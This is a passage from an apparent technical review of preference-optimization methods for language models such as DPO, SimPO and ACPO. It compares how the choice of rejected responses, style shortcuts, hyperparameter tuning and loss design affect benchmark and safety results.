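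Adding a small amount of the model's own output helped more. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of the pairs with ones containing a response from the starting model, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, although TruthfulQA fell by about two points. With weaker chosen responses, the AlpacaEval 2 gain was only about two points. The 4.9-point gain exceeds the full effect of rejected quality in the first table, but it may not come from the rejected responses alone, because the published procedure can also change the chosen response. The model writes eight responses and the best one enters the pair, replacing the original chosen response if it scores higher.

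### How two weak responses can improve a stronger model

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) emphasize the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. They argue that a model can learn from this gap even when both responses are worse than what it already writes. Their main experiments start from the same Tülu checkpoint that Pan and colleagues used, so the choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement.

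Their simplest experiment counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, used 5.9 headings per response before training. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the number to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. With DPO, the model learned the direction of the difference between the responses, and when three headings were preferred, it went far past three.

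In another experiment, the chosen responses were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own most likely outputs, so they gave the model nothing new to learn. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote the rejected responses. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 62.7, whereas DPO raised it to 64.3. This small gain depends on the rejected responses.

The larger experiment replaces most of the recipe behind Tülu 3. In the original, strong models respond to 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scores the responses for about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead had one small model write every chosen response and an even smaller model from the same family write every rejected one, without a judge. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks.

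| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu's average after DPO | Tülu's AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several stronger models | 63.0 | 32.8 |

Qwen 2.5 3B scores 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and Tülu scored twice that after learning from Qwen's responses. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' remark that nobody should expect DPO to produce responses much better than the chosen ones.

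Geng and colleagues then made 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated each model's responses from 1 to 5. Tülu's performance after training rose as the gap between the paired models' ratings grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses also stopped helping much once the model that wrote them was about as good as Tülu.

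Tülu ended up worse than before training when the chosen responses came from a 72B model and the rejected ones from a 32B or 14B model. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell during this training. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both responses are much better than the model's own, DPO makes good behaviour less likely. A strong model's honest answer can therefore be a poor choice of rejected response, even when the chosen response is slightly better.

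Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for a simple linear classifier, which is more accurate the closer its parameter vector points to the true one. A teacher with 70% accuracy has a cosine similarity of 0.59 to the true vector, and one with 60% accuracy has 0.31. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves its vector along the difference between the two teachers' directions, which has a component of 0.28 toward the true vector. The rest of the difference is error, but when there are many dimensions, random errors rarely point in the same direction as the student's own. For a student that is already 80% accurate, they calculate that at least 90% of such teacher pairs would help if there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

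*Olmo 3* (2025) has since applied the method to a major open model. It reports that further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the developers' own reasoning model worse. When they instead used the same reasoning as chosen responses and paired it with much worse rejected ones, the model could learn from the contrast through DPO.

### When a single pair of models creates a shortcut

The linear proof assumes the teachers' errors are random. Real models have consistent habits, so if one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, those habits predict which response is labeled chosen.

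Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that taking all the responses from a single pair of models can cancel the benefit of preference training. They started with a dataset in which many models wrote the responses and a judge ranked them. Six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters all improved on average after training on it. They then kept the prompts but regenerated the responses, with Qwen3-4B writing the chosen ones and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. After training on this version, half of the six models got worse, and the others either stayed about the same or gained much less than before.

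Other model pairs did little better, including Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, so a small difference in size was not the cause. For OLMo-2-1B, the model the dataset was designed for, the original data raised a four-benchmark average from 38.75 to 43.55. The average change with single pairs was −0.14.

Curci and colleagues give a formula for the shortcut. Suppose the larger model uses some stylistic feature in a share p_c of its responses and the smaller one uses it in a share p_r. A classifier that looks only at this feature identifies the chosen response with accuracy

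1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this figure. Overall averages can also miss differences in style. The larger model might use bullet points more often than the smaller one in coding answers and less often in mathematical ones, making the average difference zero. A model that recognises the topic could still use both patterns to identify the chosen response.

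Using several models to generate the responses weakens the clue, because the model that often uses bullet points sometimes supplies the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one. When Curci and colleagues added more generating models, still without a judge, most of the trained models recovered part of the lost performance. This is better evidence for the shortcut than the main comparison, which removed both the judge and the variety of generating models.

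The two delta-learning papers still disagree about using responses from a single pair of models. Geng and colleagues also trained OLMo-2-7B, and responses from a single pair of Qwen models raised its average score from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly above the 54.8 it reached with the original multi-model data. The benefit may depend on the model being trained or on how much the writing patterns of the two response-generating models differ.

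### Which of a model's own samples to reject

When both responses are sampled from the same model, they differ in rank but not in origin. RS-DPO (Khaki et al., 2024) generates several answers to each prompt and chooses the best. Pan and colleagues found that rejecting the worst answer and rejecting a random answer other than the best gave similar results on several tasks.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this in much more detail. They sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from each of four models and scored them with a reward model. They picked seven responses per prompt: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to five points set by the mean score μ and the standard deviation σ. Every pairing of the seven gave 21 datasets per model. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates when the highest-scoring response was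 the chosen one. The two base models had received only SFT before this training.

| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B base | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B base | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| μ − 2σ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| μ − σ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| μ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| μ + σ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
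| μ + 2σ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

For all four models, training worked best when the rejected response was two standard deviations below the mean. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rejected responses between that point and the mean worked almost equally well, which agrees with the RS-DPO result. Scores fell steeply when the rejected response was nearly as good as the chosen one.

Training on the very worst sample gave results 0.7 to 5 points lower for every model. It also produced the lowest loss of the six options, so Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may be off-topic or too easy to tell apart from the chosen one, as with the strictest filtering in Self-Contrast.

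This also explains why more sampling can make results worse. The usual method uses the highest-scoring sample as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five samples averages about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 200 about 2.7. Xiao and colleagues instead chose the best response from a much larger set but rejected the lowest of only five random samples. With 400 samples per prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 49.1 with their method and 42.0 with the usual one.

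Their grid can also be used to check Pan and colleagues' constant-gap result on a model's own outputs. With the gap fixed at two standard deviations, moving both responses up the scale raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 38.8 to 43.7 and then to 47.8. Both base models also improved at each step, while Mistral-7B-Instruct improved at the first step and lost part of that gain at the second. So when the gap was held constant, pairs with better responses were usually better training data, even though the rejected responses were also better.

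### When a model's own responses help

The value of training on a model's own responses also depends on how good the model already is. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained several models either on UltraFeedback's responses, which come from other models, or on pairs of their own responses. PairRM, a preference model, labelled both sets. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates, adjusted for length. The last column shows how often PairRM preferred the model's own responses to UltraFeedback's before that round of training.

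| Starting model | Before | After UltraFeedback pairs | After own pairs | Own responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B, SFT only | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 40% |
| Zephyr-7B after one round on UltraFeedback | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 66% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 35% |

(One formula in the paper reverses the two sides of this percentage, but only the reading used here fits its algorithm.)

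A model's own responses usually gave the larger gain when PairRM preferred them more than half the time. At first, training on its own responses raised Zephyr's score by 5.6 points, while training on UltraFeedback's raised it by 12.7. After a round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's own responses added 12.5 points and UltraFeedback's added only 3.0. But after a first round on its own responses, Zephyr's outputs won 58% of comparisons, and UltraFeedback's responses still helped it more in the next round.

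Sun and colleagues explain the switch by arguing that a weak model first needs varied responses to learn what the judge prefers, and needs high-quality responses once it is stronger. To separate this from the effect of who wrote the responses, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, these raised Zephyr's score only to 13.5, about the same as its own responses did. In the second round, they raised it to 29.3, compared with 23.8 for UltraFeedback's responses and 33.3 for Zephyr's own. Quality therefore seems to explain a good part of the advantage of Zephyr's own responses in the second round, and the remaining four points or so could come from their origin.

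Both responses in the pair changed in all these runs, so the results can't show which side mattered.

### Stronger chosen responses and a safety failure

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the rejected responses from the model being trained and the chosen ones from GPT-4o. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset. They then gave each model 100 harmful requests and counted how many of its responses GPT-4o gave the worst possible safety rating. The table compares three ways of making the pairs.

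| Model | GPT-4o chosen, own response rejected | Best and worst from 11 models | Best and worst of own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 25% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 30% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52% | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 66% | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 39% | 29% |

Pairing GPT-4o's responses with the model's own gave attack success rates 29 to 49 percentage points higher than using the model's own responses for both sides of each pair. These differences are far too large to be explained by the small number of test requests. The table shows that the GPT-4o pairs worked worse than the alternatives, but it doesn't show how much they changed the original models, because Wang and colleagues don't report the rates before DPO. On five general tests, the methods gave almost the same averages.

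The proposed explanation is again that the model could take a shortcut, lowering the loss by favouring GPT-4o's style over its own without learning to refuse harmful requests. GPT-4o's writing differs so much from a 7-billion-parameter model's that a linear classifier separated the chosen and rejected responses almost perfectly. During DPO, the loss on these pairs dropped close to zero within the first few steps. Across all the datasets, the safest models came from pairs that were moderately hard to separate. The responses in pairs that were very hard to separate may have differed too little in safety for the model to learn from them.

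Wang and colleagues tried to find the clue by removing likely candidates from similar pairs, in which the chosen responses were the dataset's human-preferred ones. The attack success rate started at 51%. It was 49% after matching average lengths, 60% after cleaning up formatting, and 53% after matching relevance to the prompt. So if the shortcut is the cause, it depends on something less obvious.

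Unreliable labels are another possible cause. In the GPT-4o pairs, no one checked that the model's own response was worse. These models had already received safety training, so some of their rejected responses were probably good refusals, and DPO would have made those less likely. In the other two columns, a reward model selected the responses. The 11-model pool draws on more models than the GPT-4o pairs do, yet training on it produced much safer models, which suggests that checking the labels accounts for part of the improvement.

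Using a model's own responses as both the chosen and the rejected response is not always safe either. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues described earlier, most such pairs contained two refusals, and DPO made the models refuse less often.

### Quality, likelihood and style

Changing the source of a rejected response can change how good it is, how likely the policy is to write it, and how much its style differs from the chosen response. Even the experiments that come closest to isolating one of these properties do not fully control for the others.

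| Experiment | Property varied | What else may have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues: rank among a model's own samples | Quality | Likelihood, and style in the worst samples |
| Cai and colleagues: likelihood among failed programs from one source | Likelihood | Similarity to the correct program |
| Curci and colleagues: more writers, no judge | How well style predicts the label | Size of the quality gap |
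| Wang and colleagues: matched length, format or relevance | One possible stylistic clue at a time | Which pairs or text remained |

The pattern is clearest for quality. The rejected response should be noticeably worse than the chosen one, but making it even worse helps little or does harm. There is less evidence on likelihood, and most of it comes from Cai and colleagues' experiment with code.

Style differences can harm training even when the rejected responses are the policy's own. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) tests this with models that first learn new facts through continued pretraining. Some of their rejected answers are factually wrong, while others differ from the chosen answer only in style. In one comparison, ordinary DPO made all three models worse than continued pretraining alone, whereas a version that treats the two groups of pairs differently improved them. In one of the datasets,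 the rejected answer was longer in at least 98% of pairs, typically two to three and a half times as long as the chosen one. Length was therefore a much stronger clue to which answer was rejected than it was in POVID.

The source can also change which training method appears best. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a test in which models learn to write book reviews in a particular user's style. The rejected reviews were either written by other users or generated by a language model. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for DPO and two other methods.

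| Method | Other users' reviews rejected | Synthetic reviews rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.360 | 0.332 |
| CoPE | 0.333 | 0.341 |
| DICE | 0.302 | 0.339 |

On ROUGE-1, DPO ranks first when the rejected reviews are real and last when they are synthetic. On METEOR it ranks first with both, so the reversal depends on the metric, and the comparison covers only one dataset. But anyone who saw ROUGE-1 results for only one source of rejected reviews would have attributed DPO's rank to the method.

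## How large are the differences between objectives when the data are the same?

When researchers train on the same pairs and tune every loss carefully, most DPO-style objectives score within a few points of each other. Better preference data often raises scores by more. Some published gaps between objectives are larger. Some of these probably come from poorly tuned baselines, but others are real effects of the loss.

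### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

Ivison and colleagues changed four parts of preference training one at a time. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open SFT model that averaged 56.8 across six kinds of test. After DPO on each of 14 public datasets separately, the average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

For five of the datasets, they also tried PPO, which fits a reward model to the pairs and uses it to score new responses from the policy.

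| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

With either algorithm, training on UltraFeedback scores 6.3 points higher than training on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes on chatbot responses. PPO beats DPO by only 0.7 points on average. The effect of the data depends on which datasets are compared. Under DPO, about two-thirds of Chatbot Arena's deficit comes from safety tests, and excluding Chatbot Arena reduces the range across datasets to 4.3 points. PPO's small average gain hides larger differences that partly cancel out. For example, PPO scores 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

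The other two ingredients mattered less overall. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's average on UltraFeedback from 62.2 to 62.8. Adding maths and coding prompts to PPO training lowered the average slightly with every reward model. But using only prompts from GSM8K's training set, with a large reward model, raised accuracy on GSM8K itself from 46% to 62%.

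Ivison and colleagues rank data as most important, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. Their comparison of PPO with DPO changes more than the loss, because PPO learns from samples generated during training while DPO learns from fixed pairs. They also conclude that careful scoring of the responses matters more than the quality of the models that wrote them. Pan and colleagues' later experiments qualify this conclusion, because improving the chosen responses helped a great deal.

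### DPO and SimPO on two sets of labels

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed a loss that needs no reference model. It scores a response by A(y), its average log-probability per token, and asks the chosen response to win by a margin γ:

loss = −log σ( β × [A(chosen) − A(rejected)] − γ )

Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own outputs. The model wrote five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. They first used PairRM as the reward model and later switched to the stronger ArmoRM. The two losses and two sets of labels give four models to compare. Arena-Hard, the last test in the table, consists of 500 difficult technical prompts.

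| Test | DPO, PairRM | DPO, ArmoRM | SimPO, PairRM | SimPO, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 40.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 53.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | 37.9 | 47.5 | 40.5 | 47.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 32.6 | 35.2 | 33.8 | 36.5 |

In the first row, replacing PairRM's labels with ArmoRM's better ones raised DPO's score by 7.9 points (from 40.3 to 48.2) and SimPO's by 9.0 (from 44.7 to 53.7). Switching from DPO to SimPO added 4.4 points with PairRM's labels and 5.5 with ArmoRM's. The interaction is the difference between the two gains in either comparison, 1.1 points.

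| Test | Gain from better labels (DPO / SimPO) | Gain from SimPO (PairRM / ArmoRM) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 7.9 / 9.0 | 4.4 / 5.5 | +1.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | 9.6 / 7.0 | 2.6 / 0.0 | −2.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 2.6 / 2.7 | 1.2 / 1.3 | +0.1 |

ArmoRM's better labels helped more than switching from DPO to SimPO on every test. Whether DPO or SimPO gained more from those labels depends on whether AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for length, because the labels made DPO's responses longer and SimPO's slightly shorter.

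None of these interactions is clearly different from zero. Meng and colleagues give a standard deviation of 1.4 points for each unadjusted win rate with PairRM's labels. If the other models' errors are similar and all four errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 2.8 points. Some of that error probably cancels because the models answer the same questions, but the standard error leaves out variation between training runs.

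When Meng and colleagues changed the labels, they also raised SimPO's β from 2.5 to 10 and its γ from 1.4 to 3, so SimPO's gain with the better labels may come partly from the new settings.

With the new labels, the gains from other losses varied widely. IPO, which trains the model toward a fixed gap between the two log-ratios, gained 11.2 points on the length-adjusted test. KTO, which treats each response as separately good or bad, gained 1.0. IPO's lead over KTO grew from 2.5 points to 12.7. SimPO's lead over DPO stayed nearly constant, but that doesn't carry over to other losses.

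### How much of a lead comes from tuning?

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tuned eight losses separately on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoints. Each loss was tried with at least six values of β and usually three or four learning rates, which took about 651 GPU-days in total. The table shows a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on summaries, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on six maths tests.

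| Loss | Type | Summaries | Arena-Hard | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 35.6 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
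| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores, while a pointwise loss pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down separately, however far apart they already are. Pairwise losses outperform pointwise ones by an average of 4.8 points on Arena-Hard and 1.5 on maths, but have no advantage on summaries. On Arena-Hard, every pairwise loss beats every pointwise one. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight losses rank highest, so the four pairwise losses would take the top places by chance with a probability of 1/70, or about 1.4%.

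Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to raise or lower the scores of all responses to a prompt together, which doesn't change their ranking. The gap between the two kinds of loss should be largest on tasks of medium difficulty, because the model has spare capacity on easy tasks and neither loss works well on very hard ones.

No pairwise loss is consistently best. SimPO ranks first on Arena-Hard but last on maths. It beats DPO by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard, with overlapping confidence intervals. Meng and colleagues reported a 7.5-point lead for a similar model trained on the same two datasets.

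Tuning may explain part of the difference. For DPO, Meng and colleagues searched values of β from 0.01 to 0.1, but Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best result for an 8-billion-parameter model with 0.003. The two studies used different versions of Llama, so the best value may have differed too.

The number of combinations of settings tried also matters. The ranges that Meng and colleagues list allow 48 combinations for SimPO and 12 for DPO. Even if every combination were equally good and scores varied only through noise, with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 48 would beat the best of 12 by about 0.6 points on average.

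Poor tuning can lower a win rate by far more than any gap between the tuned losses. ASFT originally had no β, and adding one and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on summaries by 43.4 points.

Li, by contrast, gave every loss the same learning rate and a β of 0.1. He trained Qwen 2.5 models on pairs of their own answers to GSM8K problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 11.5 points lower with SimPO than with DPO, and none of the other variants beat DPO by a statistically significant amount. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.0 points higher with SimPO than with DPO.

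The shared β may have put SimPO at a disadvantage. With a β of 0.1 and Li's γ of 0.5, the chosen response reaches the target margin only when it is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely per token as the rejected one. With the settings Meng and colleagues used for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a ratio of about 1.75 is enough.

Li estimates that the choice of loss changes the score by about one point, but his tests could easily have missed larger gains. ORPO's 4.1-point lead was not significant after correction for 19 comparisons. With five runs per loss and the observed variation, a variant would have needed a lead of roughly six points to reach significance. In a separate comparison with three runs each, IPO beat DPO by 52.2 to 49.1.

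GSM8K scores also partly reflect formatting. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model got 62.9% of the answers right but put only 10.7% in the required format. On MATH, a harder test that the models weren't trained for, the five methods Li compared scored within 0.54 points of each other.

More recent work gives further reasons for caution. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* reports that IPO, KTO, ORPO and the reference-free loss CPO did not consistently beat DPO at writing product reviews. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026) trained models of several sizes over a dense grid of settings. The best learning rate changed with model size, and good settings for one dataset did not carry over to another. Validation loss predicted benchmark scores poorly.

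This is a problem for experiments that change only the source of rejected responses, as the CW-DPO comparison did, because the fixed settings may suit one source better than the other. *ξ-DPO* (2026) partly addresses this for SimPO-style training by replacing β and γ with a single parameter calculated from the reward gaps in the data before training starts.

### Why a loss might help more with one source

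Length normalisation matters most when the two responses differ in length. DPO sums the gradients of all the tokens, so an 80-token rejected response contributes twice as many terms as a 40-token chosen one. SimPO divides by length, which gives each rejected token half the weight of each chosen token. If GPT-4 changes one word without changing the length, dividing by length only scales both responses by the same factor. Length normalisation should therefore help more with separately written responses than with small edits.

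Dropping the reference model changes which pairs get the most weight. DPO starts with a weight of 0.5 for every pair, whereas SimPO's starting weight depends on how likely the two responses already are under the model. The table assumes β = 2.5, γ = 1.4 and a human caption with an average log-probability of −1.2 per token.

| Rejected caption | Average log-probability | DPO's starting weight | SimPO's starting weight |
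|---|---|---|---|
| From beam search | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Human caption with one word changed | −1.95 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| From an unrelated photograph | −6 | 0.50 | 0.00002 |

SimPO concentrates on the beam-search caption. This is useful if the caption contains one of the model's habitual errors, but if the caption is correct, SimPO gives the most weight to the mislabeled pair.

SimPO gives almost no weight to the pair with the unrelated caption. On a dataset full of unlikely negatives, a model trained with SimPO would learn little from most pairs, whereas one trained with CW-DPO would still learn from the human captions.

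Meng and colleagues' results are a rough test of whether SimPO's lead depends on the source of the responses. Their base models trained on UltraFeedback responses written by other models, while their instruction-tuned models trained on responses they generated themselves.

| Model family | Test | SimPO's lead, other models' responses | SimPO's lead, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 3.8 | 4.4 |
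| Mistral | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3 | Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| Mistral | Arena-Hard | 6.2 | 4.7 |

The lead on AlpacaEval 2 is nearly the same for both sources of responses, but on Arena-Hard it is smaller when the models train on their own responses. The starting checkpoint changed along with the responses, so either change could have caused the smaller lead.

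### Real effects of the objective

Some changes to a loss have effects too large to explain as noise. Removing length normalisation from SimPO lowered its length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.5 to 11.9 for a Mistral base model and from 32.1 to 19.1 for an instruction-tuned one. Models trained without it wrote long, repetitive responses.

An SFT term in the loss also makes a large difference. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with nine losses on the same PairRM-labelled pairs. Four of these losses (RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO) include an SFT term, which trains the model directly on the chosen response.

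| Losses | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 26.0 | 68.7 |
| Four with an SFT term | 26.9 to 31.3 | 64.6 to 67.4 |
| Five without one | 33.1 to 44.7 | 43.9 to 58.2 |

Every loss with an SFT term preserved more of the model's maths ability than the losses without one, but improved its chat responses less. AlpacaEval 2 alone would not show the difference in maths. The SFT term may just have kept the models closer to where they started. The same split appears on GSM8K for the Llama 3 base model, but not for the Mistral models.

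Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the SFT term more directly by removing it from ORPO. Starting from the same SFT checkpoint, ORPO scored 13.4 on AlpacaEval 2 with the term and 24.1 without it, compared with 23.4 for DPO. ORPO's weak chat results in earlier comparisons were therefore probably due more to its SFT term than to how it scores responses.

Huang and colleagues make the case for changing the objective to prevent likelihood displacement. They argue that in vision-language models, displacement makes the policy rely less on the image and more on familiar phrases. The ACPO loss is

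loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − α × r(rejected) )

where r(y) is β × Δ(y), the reward that DPO uses. To set α, ACPO first calculates a target margin, which is a constant δ times the total number of tokens in the two responses. Then

α = [r(chosen) − target] / r(rejected)

with α kept between 0 and 1. Training treats α as a constant at each step.

Suppose the "runs" and "flies" captions have six tokens each and δ is 0.1, which makes the target 1.2. Early in training, the chosen caption's reward might be 0.2 and the rejected caption's −0.3. The formula then gives an α of 3.3, which the limit reduces to 1, so ACPO behaves exactly like DPO. Later, with rewards of 0.6 and −1.5, α is 0.4. Relative to the push on the chosen caption, the push on the rejected caption is then 40% as strong as in DPO. Once the chosen caption's reward exceeds 1.2, the push on the rejected caption stops.

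With the same δ, a pair of 100-token responses would have a target margin of 20. Plain DPO's weight is already about two billionths at that margin, so ACPO would make no practical difference for responses this long unless δ were much smaller.

ACPO's effect should also depend on how the two captions differ. Both begin with "A kitten", and under DPO the upward and downward pushes on those shared words cancel exactly. With an α of 0.4, 60% of the upward push remains, so ACPO also trains the model to produce the shared opening. Separately written captions may not share an opening. The effect would be strongest for some of Huang and colleagues' pairs, in which the model produced the rejected caption by continuing from the beginning of the chosen one.

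In the ACPO experiments, ACPO reversed the fall in the chosen responses' rewards that occurred under DPO, while keeping a wide margin over the rejected responses. Together with ACPO's lead in the earlier controlled comparison, this is good evidence that the objective can matter, but it doesn't establish that ACPO's rule for α is necessary. GPT-4o wrote the chosen captions, so ACPO may have gained partly by imitating GPT-4o more closely. The natural comparison would be DPO with an added SFT term, but none of the five baselines includes such a term.
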